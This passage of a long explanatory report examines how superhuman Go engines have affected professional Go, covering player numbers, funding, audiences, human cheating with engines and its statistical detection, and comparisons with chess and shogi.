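Age may explain part of the difference between the two men. Shin was a teenager when AlphaGo beat Lee, and he has spent his whole time at the top knowing that engines were stronger. Lee had been a professional for two decades before he had to accept that.

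Younger players could even more easily have chosen another career. In November 2026 Akira Nuybutara finished first in the Nihon Ki-in's winter entrance examination with 13 wins and two losses, and will become the first Go professional from Thailand, according to the association's *2027年度 冬季採用棋士決定のお知らせ*. Nuybutara was eight at the time of Lee's match and joined the association's trainees in 2023, evidently having decided that the engines do not spoil a career in Go.

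### Players and schools

Nobody appears to have compared today's professionals, tournaments, prize money, pupils and viewers in China, Japan and South Korea with those before 2016. Even the number of people who play Go is uncertain. The International Go Federation questioned its member associations a month before Lee's match, but its *Go Population Survey* (2016) says that some answers were rough estimates because the associations had no data.

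Counting professionals would not help much either, because an association decides how many candidates to admit, and a professional can keep the title without earning much from tournaments. In *Scenarios for the future of pro go*, the forum user Fairbairn suggests that the number of professionals today who don't have to teach is not much above the dozen or so players the Japanese state once supported. That is a rough guess, but most professionals do depend on teaching.

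South Korea has the best records, and they show that Go was losing players before engines could have had any effect. In a 2016 Gallup Korea survey, 23 per cent of adults said they enjoyed Go, down from 26 per cent in an earlier survey. Ko (2022) reports in *Korea's only university department teaching 'Go' faces closure* that Gallup conducted the 2016 survey before Lee's match.

Few of those players are young, though the sources disagree on how few. Ko reports that 9 per cent of people aged 20 to 35 were interested in Go, while a post in the forum thread *Opinion Poll* puts the share who play at 19 per cent. In 2021 the Culture Ministry said that people in their 20s and 30s made up 9 per cent of all players, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Go Rank and Grade System Standardized... Skill Measurement Using AI*. If about a third of adults are in that age group and 23 per cent of all adults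 play, the ministry's figure means that only about 6 per cent of young adults play, which makes Ko's number more believable than the forum's.

Nam Chi-hyung, the professor of Go at Myongji University, thinks these figures promise a bright future for the game, because most players are old and South Korea will have more old people. That could be true for a decade or two, but after that Go will need the young adults it now lacks.

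Go in South Korea will also have fewer children to recruit from. Births fell from 438,420 in 2015 to 254,457 in 2025, according to the Korean news outlet Sidae (2026). If the same share of children learned Go, the number of pupils would eventually fall by about 42 per cent, even if engines had no effect. High-school baseball nevertheless gained 900 players over the same ten years and now has 3,264, which Sidae connects to the strength of the professional game. The Culture Ministry planned to expand its Go classroom project from six schools to sixty by 2026, but that figure was a target and does not show how many children kept playing.

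Myongji University's Department of Baduk Studies, the only one in the country, stopped admitting students in 2025. The university blamed declining interest in Go and its own finances. In July 2024 the Seoul High Court had rejected an attempt by 69 students, teachers and would-be applicants to prevent this, according to Lee Tae-hee in *Closure of Myongji University's Go department will proceed, Seoul High Court says*.

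The finances are easier to confirm. Myongji's original plan would also have closed mathematics, physics, chemistry and philosophy, and student numbers across South Korea had fallen by 18 per cent in a decade, according to The Korea Times (2024). The university cited the Gallup survey as evidence of declining interest, but the survey was six years old by then and predated the match. The closure is a loss for Go, but there is little reason to blame engines for it.

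### Money

Companies have traditionally paid for much of professional Go, and in South Korea their support is shrinking, according to 정호영 (2026), in *바둑에 9년간 300억 정부 예산 투입…성과는 ‘깜깜이’*. The article gives no sponsorship figures or reasons for the decline. The state has made up some of the loss. In 2018 parliament passed a Go promotion law, which the former champion Cho Hunhyun had introduced as a legislator. Between 2019 and 2026 the government gave the professional and amateur associations 26.15 billion won, or about 3.3 billion a year.

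That income is not secure. In 2024 the government cut it by 60 per cent, to 1.54 billion won, partly because the two associations' projects overlapped and partly because of general subsidy cuts. A year later, under a new government, it rose to a record 3.9 billion won. These swings followed the national budget, and there is no sign that Go engines caused them.

Professionals' incomes were already insecure and unequal before AlphaGo. *Analysis of the Current Welfare Payments System in Korea Baduk Association* (Kim Jin-hwan, 2014) found that the association's payments to its professionals were unstable and unevenly distributed.

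Engines have also brought some new money into Go. 정명진 (2026), in *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간*, reports that a business newspaper and a mathematics textbook publisher staged Shin's handicap match against KataGo in July 2026. But the organisers want to invite only the world's top player each year, so the prize money won't go to other professionals.

The Japanese Go association Nihon Ki-in will close its Go centre in Yurakucho, central Tokyo, on 14 February 2027. The public can play there, take classes and pay for teaching games. Nihon Ki-in gave "various circumstances" as the reason and has not decided whether the centre will move. High rent, ageing customers or competition from online play could each explain the closure. The association's business plan for 2016, *平成28年度事業計画*, also lists income from diplomas and instructors' certificates, property rental, and sales of books and other goods.

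### How large is the audience?

The best-known audience figures come from the AlphaGo match. Google reported in 2016 that tens of millions of people in China watched it live, that a hashtag for it drew 200 million page views on the social network Weibo, and that sales of Go boards jumped in South Korea. These figures measure interest in one exceptional event and don't show how many people watched an ordinary Chinese title match before 2016, or how many do now.

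A television drama had a similar effect seven years later. In the Netflix series *The Glory*, the heroine learns Go as part of a plan for revenge. In the three weeks after its release, the online mall Gmarket sold 134 per cent more Go products and 67 per cent more Go books than a year earlier, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Song Hye-kyo Interested After Watching Big Go Game*. Universities asked for lectures, and the Korea Baduk Association sent professionals to give them. Lee may well be right that his match made Go more popular for a time, but such a surge can fade within months, and neither surge had anything to do with how well professionals were playing.

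### Why people watch people

Fans of human Go enjoy what the commentator Park Jeong-sang misses in games between engines. "Watching that process unfold is fun," the 27-year-old amateur Kim Dae-hui told Michelle Kim, referring to how players answer each other's choices with their own. A spectator who sees a professional abandon a threatened group can guess why and find out twenty moves later whether it was wise. An engine's move often has no reason that a spectator could guess.

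The result of a game between humans often stays uncertain because a player who is behind at move 100 can still hope the opponent will make a mistake. Strong engines rarely lose a clear lead.

Knowing the players' histories can also give people a reason to care about a game, even if they don't understand the moves. According to the same Asia Business Daily article, Korean fans still talk about the five players who took their country from the edge of the Go world to its centre. They include Cho Hunhyun and Lee Changho, who became Cho's pupil in 1984, turned professional at 11 and eventually overtook him.

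But fans also watch engines play against people. Nate Morse told Lantz that games in which the engine FineArt gives a professional two handicap stones are quite popular online. The AlphaGo match drew a far larger audience than Go usually gets. Like ordinary tournaments, these events give fans a person to cheer for. A preference for human players protects professionals from being replaced on the board by KataGo, but people may still watch less Go than they used to. No one seems to have measured that.

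### What the win-rate bar changed

During Lee's match in 2016, viewers relied on commentators, who were often unsure who was ahead. Many broadcasts now show an engine's estimate of each player's chance of winning, as a bar or graph beside the board that updates after every move. A beginner can see who is ahead, and a bad move shows up as a sudden drop, sometimes before the player notices the mistake.

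This creates a new kind of suspense. When Shin feared he was losing the second game of the July match, anyone watching the graph knew he was still well ahead.

The win-probability bar can also mislead viewers. A 95 per cent lead is less safe than it appears when both players are tired humans, and a one-point mistake in a close endgame can look like a huge one. KataGo's score estimate is often a better guide.

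Commentators have lost some of their authority because any amateur can now check their judgments with a free program. Before, when a 9-dan called a move bad, at least the people watching at home treated that as final. Commentators can still interpret the engine's numbers and point out which lines a human is likely to get wrong, which the win rate doesn't show. A move that loses half a point but avoids a dangerous fight may be the better choice for a person.

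Teachers have more to lose, because many professionals depend on lessons. A student with KataGo no longer needs a professional to find the mistakes in a game. In the experiment at a Chinese Go school, pupils improved faster with an AI teacher. Human teachers can still choose what a pupil should work on, explain it in words and keep the pupil interested. Whether enough people will pay for that is unclear, because nobody has published what professionals earned from teaching before and after engines arrived.

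Engines may also take over grading amateurs. The Culture Ministry's 2021 plan included an AI system for assessing players' strength, and the two Korean associations received about 230 million won for research on standardising such tests. A free and accurate grade from a program would be serious competition for the diplomas sold by associations such as Nihon Ki-in.

### Which other work has the same protection?

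Tournament professionals are protected from being replaced by engines by the rules and by the audience's preference for human players. Most other work, including some of what Go professionals do for a living, has neither protection.

| Work | What the customer pays for | What keeps a program from taking over |
|---|---|---|
| Playing in a tournament | A contest between people | Rules and taste |
| Commenting on a game | An explanation from someone viewers like | Taste |
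| Teaching Go | Progress and encouragement | Taste, and anything a teacher still does better |
| Grading an amateur | A correct grade | Nothing, if the program is accurate |
| Reading medical scans | A correct diagnosis | Laws on who may make a diagnosis |
| Washing skyscraper windows | Clean windows | The limits of today's machines |

Go's ban on programs in human tournaments is also more durable than most laws that reserve work for people. A tournament that let KataGo enter would no longer be selling what its audience wants, so the organisers have a strong reason to keep the ban. A law that allows only doctors to make diagnoses exists to protect patients. If a program became safer than doctors, protecting patients would be a reason to change the law.

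Athletes are in the same position as Go players, and so are musicians when people come to see them perform. A composer of background music for advertisements probably isn't, because few listeners know or care who wrote it. Lee's television jobs are the least protected, because they are safe only until somebody builds a machine that does them more cheaply.

At the conference where Lee spoke in September 2026, Kim Deok-jin, the head of an IT research institute, said that the Go players who kept studying and questioning the engines' moves had pulled ahead, and that employees should likewise debate with AI until they find methods of their own, 장 reports. That may be good advice for an employee, but a company doesn't need a fixed number of people the way a Go match needs two human players. If better tools let five employees do the work of ten, the company can keep only five.

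Lee's view of society is less optimistic than Kim's. According to Jo's *The Match of the Century Against AlphaGo* (2026), he told a business forum in July 2026 that AI would widen social gaps and that conviction, philosophy and narrative belong only to humans. Shin said something similar about telling a story through Go. Fans will pay for that story, but hospitals and accounting firms mostly sell results.

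Lee's loss of purpose may apply to more occupations than Shin's success does. TNW took Lee's retirement as a sign that AI can discourage people at the top of a field, whereas most discussion had been about factories and farms. Lee also had other reasons for retiring, which weakens the example, and Shin is an obvious exception. But many people in research and the arts work for the reason Lee gave, to find something nobody has found before, and a rule reserving their jobs for humans would not restore that sense of purpose.

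## What happens when players consult an engine during a game?

Players who train with KataGo still choose their own moves in tournament games, but those who secretly run it during a game let the engine replace their judgement and only have to place the stones. Tournament rules forbid this, but it happens, and it shows how readily people let an engine play for them when doing so is easy.

### Suspensions in Korea and China

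In January 2020, a player in a Korean professional qualifying tournament filmed the board with a hidden camera. An accomplice at a nearby internet café received the pictures and entered the moves into an engine. A Seoul court gave the player a suspended one-year prison sentence and 120 hours of community service, according to Lee Jung-yoon in *Eastern District Court Sentences Baduk Player to 1 Year Imprisonment*.

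Cheating online takes much less effort. In an online tournament that September, a 13-year-old professional beat a 9-dan player ranked seventh in Korea. Her opponent suspected she had used an engine, and she later admitted it. Park (2020) reports in *Go player cheated using AI* that the Korea Baduk Association suspended her for a year. The association took her age and remorse into account, according to Lim in The Asia Business Daily. For later offenders, it introduced three-year suspensions or a permanent ban. It can also suspend a suspect for 30 days as an emergency measure.

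In March 2022, a professional in China was suspended for a year for using an engine in an online qualifier. Global Times reported that the organisers had required every player to have a supervisor present, but that this player's supervisors failed to do their job.

A much longer ban followed an over-the-board team championship in December 2024. Referees making a routine check caught a 19-year-old with a phone, according to Global Times. She had hidden it under the table and used it to run an engine. The Chinese Weiqi Association (*weiqi* is the Chinese name for Go) banned her for eight years and revoked her rank. Sixth Tone's *China Bans Teenage Go Player for Using AI to Cheat* (2025) adds that 73 per cent of her moves matched an engine's and that her win rate had risen from 39 to 71 per cent in a year. Those figures raised suspicion, but the phone is much stronger evidence that she cheated.

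A player who accuses another of cheating without such evidence can be punished. After a Chinese professional beat Shin Jin-seo in a world championship semi-final in December 2022, a national teammate hinted online that the winner had cheated. Ryu's *Did the Chinese Player Who Defeated Shin Jinseo Use 'AI Tricks'?* reports that the teammate offered no clear evidence but proposed a match in a room with all signals blocked and no toilet breaks. The association investigated, found no evidence of cheating and suspended the accuser for six months, Global Times reported.

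### Signs of an engine

When there is no physical evidence, such as a phone, investigators usually start with the match rate, the share of a player's moves that are also an engine's first choice. *How to catch cheaters online*, by a professional who writes as antti (2020), describes a case few people would call difficult, in which 46 of a player's 50 moves were KataGo's first choice. The player had called himself "god of go" and was insulting a strong Japanese professional while beating him.

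Lower match rates are harder to interpret. A reader called yakago sent antti a game played without help. By antti's count, 31 of its 46 moves matched KataGo, as many as in a suspect's game. Most of the moves in yakago's game belonged to standard sequences, and anyone who has learned a joseki from KataGo will match KataGo when playing it.

Yakago's match rate was far higher than Shin Jin-seo's in the Korean league, but that isn't suspicious in itself, because the league study and antti's count may have used different engines and covered different parts of the game. The 73 per cent in the Chinese case is hard to judge for the same reason. Investigators can leave out obvious moves and standard sequences, but may then have too few moves left to prove anything.

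A finer measure is how many points each move loses. In *Derived Metrics for the Game of Go*, Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020) found that two strong players who were probably playing honestly lost about 0.65 points per move. In a game where they suspected both players of cheating, the players lost only 0.20 and 0.25 points per move. No one had confessed in either game, so a professional's judgement was the basis for calling one game honest and the other suspect. But the same tools helped to catch a player in a real online tournament, who then admitted cheating.

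The Korean teenager's confession allowed a better check. Shin and colleagues graded the first 50 moves she made in each of her 52 professional games. In the game where she cheated, her moves lost an average of 1.02 percentage points of win rate, compared with 2.35 in the other 51. The medians were closer, at 0.60 and 0.75 points, so her typical move was hardly better. Most of the difference came from avoiding big mistakes, which an honest player can also do on a good day.

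Timing can also reveal a cheat. A player who has to enter the opponent's move and wait for the engine may take five seconds over every reply, easy or difficult. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen also look for a player who makes almost no mistakes until the win rate reaches about 98 per cent and then starts losing points. Engines often play like this, but people do too, as Shin Jin-seo did in his third game against KataGo. A careful cheat can also vary the timing and add a few mistakes.

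Investigators often compare a player's online games with the same player's rank or over-the-board results. In an online tournament that antti helped to run, one suspect was playing well above his official rank. The organisers had him play another game on a video call while sharing his screen, and concluded that his rank was wrong. A player who has improved quickly by studying with an engine may look much like one who is consulting it during a game.

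### The European ban that an appeal overturned

The Pandanet Go European Team Championship is an online league for national teams. In March 2018, after a protest from the Israeli team, a referee decided that an Italian player had used the engine Leela. Pandanet (2018) announced that the referee had forfeited all the player's games that season and banned him from the league for that season and the next. According to the Go teacher Ashe Vazquez Nuñez, the accusers argued that his online moves resembled Leela's more than his over-the-board moves did.

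The Italian team appealed, and in May the PGETC Appeals Commission reversed the decision. In its *Decision on the Italian Appeal*, the commission accepted that the player's exceptional results explained the suspicion and that the referee had acted in good faith. But it found weaknesses in the analysis and ruled that nobody had proved the player broke any rules. It thought proving outside help in an internet game was "hard if not impossible" with the tools available.

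Players had already been testing the evidence themselves. A contributor to the forum thread *Decision* analysed another of the accused player's wins and found that 31 of his 50 moves were Leela's first choice, compared with 34 for the opponent he beat. This doesn't rule out cheating in a different game, but it shows that a high match rate proves little without a comparison.

### How an honest player can be accused

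Suppose organisers check one player in each of 5,000 games, using a test that detects every cheat and wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest players. The probability that a flagged player cheated still depends on how common cheating is.

| Players who cheat | Cheats flagged | Honest players flagged | Chance that a flagged player cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 50 | 100 | 98 | 51% |
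| 1 in 10 | 500 | 90 | 85% |

The first row follows an example in the slides *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, which put the rate of cheating in face-to-face chess at roughly 1 in 5,000. At that rate, almost every ban based on the test alone would punish an honest player.

Repeated testing flags more honest players. If organisers run the same test after each of nine rounds, and its errors are independent, an honest player has about a one in six chance of being flagged at least once. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, propose a method for chess that allows continuous monitoring without this problem. It also checks whether a player's accuracy rises just after positions become difficult, which an overall match rate doesn't show. They tested it on simulated players, so its performance on real cheats is unknown.

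A contributor to *Decision* (2018) pointed out another problem with choosing a game because it looks suspicious. If someone reports a game because it resembles Leela's play, that resemblance is no longer an independent test. Similarly, any particular golfer is very unlikely to hit a hole-in-one, but among thousands someone eventually will, and an investigator who picks out that golfer afterwards can't use the tiny probability as evidence of cheating.

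### Cameras and standards of proof

Four months after the appeal, the European league began requiring every player to promise not to use outside help. Video calls became compulsory for the top division and the youth team championships in the 2023/24 season, according to the European Go Federation's *Fair-Play Guide for online Go tournaments* (2025). Players must keep their faces in view, record the call and avoid headphones. The federation's current *Rule Set for the Pandanet Go European Team Championship* requires video from everyone in the league. A team caught cheating loses the match on all four boards, plus four match points. A second offence disqualifies it for the rest of that season and the next two.

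A camera pointed at a player's face does little against a determined cheat, who can read an engine's moves on the same screen as the game. In 2021, the Paris International Tournament asked its stronger players to film from the side so that the screen and mouse hand were visible too (*Fair play and camera use*, 2021). Even then, antti notes, an accomplice could suggest moves, or the player could leave an engine running in another room and check it on the way to the toilet.

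Some players dislike the cameras. Javaness2, in *PGETC with Skype*, complained that nobody seemed to have consulted the players.

Organisers also have to decide how sure to be before punishing anyone. The American Go Association's *AGA FairPlay Online Go Tournament Rules and Procedures* require "clear and convincing" evidence for anything beyond a warning. They also keep complaints confidential and allow penalties for players who repeatedly make complaints that turn out to be false. The Australian Go Association's *AGA Online Go Tournaments* calls a professional's opinion that someone used an engine "nowhere good enough".

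Adin, who manages player ranks on a Go server, told antti that such caution drives honest players away. Adin would accept penalising an innocent player in 1 to 5 per cent of cases. At 5 per cent, ten of every 200 penalised players would be honest, and Adin guesses that one of those ten would give up online Go. The server could remove a player's rank without calling it a conviction, and the player could open a new account.

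This is a reasonable policy for anonymous games with nothing at stake, but its error rate is hard to achieve. If one player in 50 cheats, a test that wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest players will flag more than twice as many honest players as cheats. In a tournament under real names, a mistake can also damage someone's career.

### A school with nothing to win

Money, titles and careers explain much of the cheating in professional Go, but students also cheated in a practice league with no prizes or ratings. Vazquez Nuñez describes the league in a 2026 essay about teaching at an online Go school that opened during the pandemic. The teachers had not expected cheating to be a problem. Soon some students were producing better games than their teachers could, and in a few games both sides played the engine's top moves from start to finish.

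Vazquez Nuñez estimates that about half the students used an engine in at least one game and that one in ten did so habitually. The teachers responded by hinting that suspicious games were too good to review. Some students confessed privately, and Vazquez Nuñez interviewed many of them over the following years.

Few of the students who cheated had planned to. They often had an engine running on a second monitor and looked at it when they got stuck on a difficult or annoying move. Others were afraid of looking incompetent in front of the school. Some of these students set a limit on how many points a move could lose and rejected any that lost more.

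The students told Vazquez Nuñez that they were still making the choices and that the engine helped them express ability they already had. Vazquez Nuñez thinks they were fooling themselves, because a player who always has the engine's answer available never finds out whether they could have found it alone.

Vazquez Nuñez concludes from this that people will give up their part in a culture even when nobody pays them to, and extends the warning from Go to the economy and to human autonomy in general.

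This is one teacher's account of one school, and the estimate that half the students cheated depends partly on how well the teachers could recognise engine moves. If cheating was that common, most of their suspicions were probably right, as the last row of the table suggests, but those suspicions are also part of the evidence that it was common. The confessions show that some students cheated, but not how many. Even by the teacher's estimate, about half the students never used an engine, although little was stopping them.

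### Were the students giving anything up?

Several readers of the essay objected that players have always borrowed moves. Amateurs copied professionals and looked up joseki long before AlphaGo, often without understanding them. This is a good defence of studying with an engine, but it works less well for a student who consults one throughout a game, because someone who has memorised a joseki still has to decide when to play it.

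Another reader thought the essay had missed the main wrong, which is deceiving the opponent. Someone who signs up to play a person expects one, and could have played an engine at home. This explains why cheating is unfair, but Vazquez Nuñez is asking a different question, because two players who agreed to use engines would deceive nobody and still not be playing much Go.

The claim that students cheated without any incentive is easier to challenge. One reader pointed out that people care about the status that winning brings, even without a prize. The students who were afraid of looking incompetent fit that explanation well, since they gave up their own moves in exchange for the school's good opinion. The students who consulted the engine out of curiosity or laziness are better examples of people giving something up for almost nothing.

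Rules also seem to make a large difference. Vazquez Nuñez reports that in important online tournaments during the pandemic, even token camera checks stopped nearly all cheating, although a determined cheat could easily have evaded them. Vazquez Nuñez also accepts that chess sites limit the problem better because they detect engine use automatically and are willing to punish it, though another reader replied that cheating remains common there just below the top level. If a webcam is enough to make most players choose their own moves again, whether they let an engine play for them depends heavily on how easy it is.

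## Did chess and shogi players fare the same way?

Professional chess and shogi, like professional Go, have survived engines that no human can beat. But there is no evidence in either game of the sudden improvement that Go professionals made after 2016. Chess engines overtook people gradually, and elite players improved gradually too. In shogi, the main study counts wins and losses, which cannot show whether players as a whole have become stronger.

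### When engines overtook the players

Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it was a supercomputer that players could not use at home. Chess players did not have superhuman engines of their own until about the early 2000s. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) reports that by then top players were saying they could no longer match the best engines running on an ordinary PC. Judit Polgár, one of the world's leading grandmasters at the time, told The New Atlantis that players without an engine were falling behind.

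The gap has since grown much wider. Anicker (2025), in *When machines take over*, puts the best engine's rating at 3,642 and the highest rating any human has reached, Magnus Carlsen's, at 2,882. The difference of 760 points is about the distance between a good amateur and the world champion, though it is only a rough guide because the two ratings come from separate pools of opponents.

Shogi professionals stayed ahead of computers for longer than chess players did. A shogi player can put captured pieces back on the board as their own, which gives each side far more moves to choose from than in chess. *AI, Ageing and Brain-Work Productivity* (Yamamura and Hayashi, 2022) reports that an engine lost to the leading professional Akira Watanabe in 2007, that an engine first beat a professional in 2013, and that in 2017 an engine won both its games against the holder of Meijin, the most prestigious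 title. Shogi and Go professionals therefore lost their lead at about the same time, more than a decade after chess players.

### Training with machines weaker than the masters

In *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) compared the same people in conventional and engine-assisted chess tournaments and found that consulting an engine during a game can make a player's traditional skills obsolete. That finding doesn't cover training with an engine, for which chess had a natural experiment that Go lacks.

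The first commercial chess computer, Chess Challenger, went on sale in the West in 1977. By 1981, worldwide sales of such machines were about 1.4 million. Soviet players had almost none until 1989, because no Soviet factory made a competitive model and a Western embargo kept microchips out. If the machines helped people play better, Western players should have pulled ahead after 1977, and Soviet players should have caught up after 1989.

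In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) tested this with about 20,000 tournament players and more than 500,000 games from 1970 to 2000. They compared players' results before and after machines became available in their region, allowing for age and for changes that affected both regions. They found no systematic difference between players in the two regions before 1977. Western players then gained an advantage, which disappeared after 1989.

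On average, access to chess computers raised a player's rating by 11 Elo points. A player with that gain would score about 51.6 points instead of 50 in 100 games against a previously equal opponent, counting a draw as half a point. In games between Western and Soviet players, access raised the chance of winning by 6 percentage points, which is more than an 11-point rating gain would produce. One likely reason is that Western players improved together, so they could gain few rating points by playing one another.

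The researchers also had Stockfish, a leading chess engine, grade 21 million moves, measuring mistakes in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Players with access made slightly smaller mistakes, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. The improvement was clearer when they played White. Early machines always opened the same way as White, so people usually took White when practising against them. The difference between White and Black is consistent with players learning from that practice, though it was not statistically significant either.

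The Soviet Union was also opening up around 1989, and its players could travel more freely to foreign tournaments. That might explain why they caught up, but not why Western players had pulled ahead.

#### Who gained

The benefit went mainly to players weaker than the best machine on sale that year. The earliest machines played like amateurs at best, so masters could learn little from them. As the machines improved, stronger players began to benefit. The researchers sorted players by the same yearly rating they were trying to explain, so the size of this difference is less certain than its direction.

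Players in countries with few tournaments also gained more. The benefit was about a quarter smaller where chess events were one standard deviation more frequent than average. Players with access to the machine entered fewer tournaments, which suggests it replaced some of their practice against people.

Training with a machine was an imperfect substitute for practice against people, because machines don't lose concentration as tired humans do. Gaessler and Piezunka counted the worst tenth of moves as blunders. When an opponent blundered, a player without access to machines became about 32 percentage points more likely to win, compared with about 30 for a player with access. Players with access still won more often overall, so this weakness offset only part of the benefit. The researchers suggest that a machine might train people better if it occasionally made a human mistake.

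#### Why Go engines are different

A chess computer of the 1980s was a practice opponent that was always available and played sensible moves. It stopped being useful once the player became stronger than it, but no professional Go player has outgrown the program KataGo.

This difference helps explain who benefited in each game. In Go, the top professionals reduced their opening errors almost as much as the weakest did. Early chess computers gave the best players no comparable benefit. Vladimir Kramnik grew up in Russia without such tools and still became world champion. The chess experiment is therefore good evidence that people can learn from playing a machine, but its 11 points are weak evidence of how much they can learn from a superhuman one.

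### Grandmasters improved without a jump

Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite chess players over four decades. They looked for faster improvement in the late 1990s, when powerful PCs and the internet spread, and in the late 2010s, when engines based on neural networks arrived.

Players' decisions mostly improved at a steady rate, regardless of age. Only the youngest top players improved markedly in the late 1990s, and neural-network engines had no significant effect on the best players. *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, an earlier analysis of 2.8 million decisions, had reported jumps both in the late 1990s and when neural-network engines arrived, but the larger study did not confirm this.

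The record for youngest grandmaster follows a similar pattern. Bobby Fischer earned the title at 15 years and 6 months in 1958, and Polgár beat that record by two months in 1991. By 2002 the record was down to 12 years and 7 months. Over the next two decades it fell by only three more months.

Steady improvement is harder to credit to engines than a sudden rise. Chess players gained game databases, online opponents and stronger engines over the same decades, and they were already improving when engines were too weak for a grandmaster to learn from. The quality of Go professionals' openings had stayed level for 66 years before it rose, so other causes could explain much less of the improvement.

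The timing of the engines could explain the contrast. In chess, neural networks replaced engines that were already far stronger than any human, whereas Go professionals went from having no useful engine to a superhuman one within about two years. Elite chess players may also have had less room to improve.

### What players took from AlphaZero

After DeepMind's self-taught AlphaZero took up chess in 2017, grandmasters studied its games much as Go professionals had studied AlphaGo's.

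The clearest example of chess players borrowing from AlphaZero is advancing the pawns at the edges of the board, which AlphaZero often did to restrict its opponent. Chess teachers had long told players to fight for the centre first and regarded early pawn moves on the sides as slow and weakening. Anicker reports that grandmasters adopted these advances almost immediately and that they are now common in elite chess. In June 2019 Carlsen, then world champion, called AlphaZero his hero and said he had "become a very different player in terms of style".

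Carlsen's words are good evidence of influence but not of better moves. The plan spread quickly, as the 3-3 invasion did in Go, but the best players' accuracy did not change significantly. Anicker believes that elite players have deliberately become slightly less precise in recent years.

### Playing to win instead of playing the best move

Top players often play the first 10 to 20 moves of a game from memory, according to TechSpot. They choose and test these moves with an engine beforehand. In one game Anicker describes, a French grandmaster faced a prepared piece sacrifice 18 moves into his favourite opening.

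If both players have prepared the same line, the game can easily end in a draw. Many players therefore choose an early move that is slightly worse by the engine's measure, to reach a position their opponent hasn't studied. This may give them a better chance of winning. According to the London Review of Books, Carlsen is known for using unusual moves to escape computer-prepared lines.

This weakens accuracy as a measure of chess skill. *Chess as a prediction model of the artificial intelligence* makes the related point that an engine may rate a move as bad because of a refutation 48 moves deep that no human would find. A tournament player is trying to win, so a move that sets a human opponent difficult problems can be the right choice even if an engine would refute it.

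In chess, as in Go, players can win games with memorised moves even if they don't understand them. But a commentator at the 2024 world championship called the gap between computer preparation and players' own understanding "terrible". According to Anicker, players often go wrong soon after an opponent leaves the line they have memorised.

Engines have also influenced the moves people find for themselves. Kasparov wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (The New York Review of Books, 2010) that "humans today are starting to play more like computers". Unlike an accuracy score, his observation doesn't show whether they chose such moves from memory or from judgement.

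### A larger audience for chess

Chess is better evidence than Go that a game can grow after engines surpass people. Anicker describes more tournaments, new audiences on streaming sites and larger prize funds. Chess.com runs events with prizes that rival those of the most important tournaments held by FIDE, the international chess federation. One of the world's best players said in 2024 that he would not have entered the qualifying tournament for the world championship if he couldn't make videos about his games for his followers.

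Engines helped build this audience. At the 2013 world championship, the commentators chose not to use one, so viewers with an engine at home could see at once when the experts were wrong. A year later, the broadcasters added a bar showing which side the engine rated as ahead, but hid its recommended moves.

Faster games and the players' personalities probably matter at least as much. Chess organisers have also tried heart-rate monitors and a booth where players can confide their plans during a game. All of this draws attention to the people playing. In *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, Ashe Vazquez Nuñez notes that only a few hundred people at a time watch the yearly computer chess championship online.

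Go broadcasts also show a win-rate bar, but there is no comparable evidence that Go's audience has grown, so the bar alone doesn't seem to be enough to draw a larger audience. Chess had large English-language platforms that could turn curious viewers into players and sell them lessons, and those businesses may have contributed more to its growth than the strength of its engines did.

### Did shogi become a younger person's game?

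In 1996 the shogi professional Shuji Sato said he could only pray that engines would never win, because demand for professionals would disappear if they did. Yamamura and Hayashi think engines instead made shogi more popular, partly because viewers who don't understand a position can now see who is ahead. They do not measure the audience.

To study the role of age, the researchers collected 88,788 professional games from 1968 to 2019 and divided them into three periods: before computers became common, the years of databases and the internet, and the years from 2013, when engines began to beat professionals. They then estimated how a player's chance of winning depended on both players' ages, their ratings and the age at which each had turned professional.

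Older players did worse in all three periods. Yamamura and Hayashi conclude that engines made this decline steeper, perhaps because older players find it harder to keep up when ideas change so fast. Watanabe has said that a standard move used to take about ten years to establish and now takes a day.

The paper's own estimates don't support that conclusion well. The decline with age slows as players get older, and the term for this slowing is the same size in all three periods. It isn't statistically significant in the most recent period, which has the fewest games, so Yamamura and Hayashi left it out when they drew the curve for those years. The decline looks steeper in that curve because it never slows.

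With every term kept, the results below show how many percentage points lower a player's chance of winning is at 45 than at 21, averaged over the estimates for the two sides.

| Period | All professionals | Games between players aged 45 or under |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1989 | 9 | 10.5 |
| 1990–2012 | 14.5 | 16 |
| 2013–2019 | 14.5 | 15.5 |

The advantage of youth grew between the first and second periods, before engines could beat professionals, and then stayed about the same. Databases and the internet are more plausible causes than engines. Yamamura and Hayashi write that older masters had relied on experience and psychological tricks, which counted for less once anyone could look up the latest games.

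These figures also compare players with equal ratings. A rating takes time to reflect a young player's improvement or an older player's decline, so the estimates partly measure that delay and don't capture the whole advantage of being young.

#### Talent and early starts

Yamamura and Hayashi also asked whether engines help less talented players catch up. They used the age at which someone turned professional as a sign of talent, since every Meijin in the period had done so as a teenager. Those who turned professional younger won more often, but their advantage was smaller from 2013 to 2019 than before. Watanabe likewise thinks the gap in skill has narrowed because anyone can use an engine.

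That is a reasonable interpretation of the win rates, but an early start also reflects good teaching and years of practice. The paper's predictions for different starting ages are less reliable, because its worked example squares the difference between two ages instead of subtracting their squares. For 1968–1989, this mistake increases the gap between starting at 21 and starting at 26 from about 1 percentage point to about 7.

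The claim that engines make professionals retire earlier is even weaker. The study did not measure retirement ages before and after engines arrived, and only seven of 301 professionals had left before 45 because of poor results.

In Go, by contrast, younger professionals improved their opening moves more than older professionals did after engines arrived. An equivalent shogi study would have to grade the moves themselves.

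### What doesn't carry over to Go

Chess players can memorise an opening as a sequence for the whole board because the pieces start in fixed places and many replies are nearly forced. The first ten moves of a chess game, five by each side, can be played in about 69 trillion ways, while the first ten stones on an empty Go board can be placed in about 3 × 10²⁵ ways, ignoring captures. Most of these sequences are absurd in both games, but professional Go games also reach positions not found in earlier recorded games sooner, often before move 10. At that point a chess grandmaster may still be far from the end of a prepared line.

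Go players who have memorised corner sequences still have to decide how to fit them together. Chess players can reach the middle of the game on prepared moves alone, so copying could explain more of a grandmaster's early accuracy than of a Go professional's.

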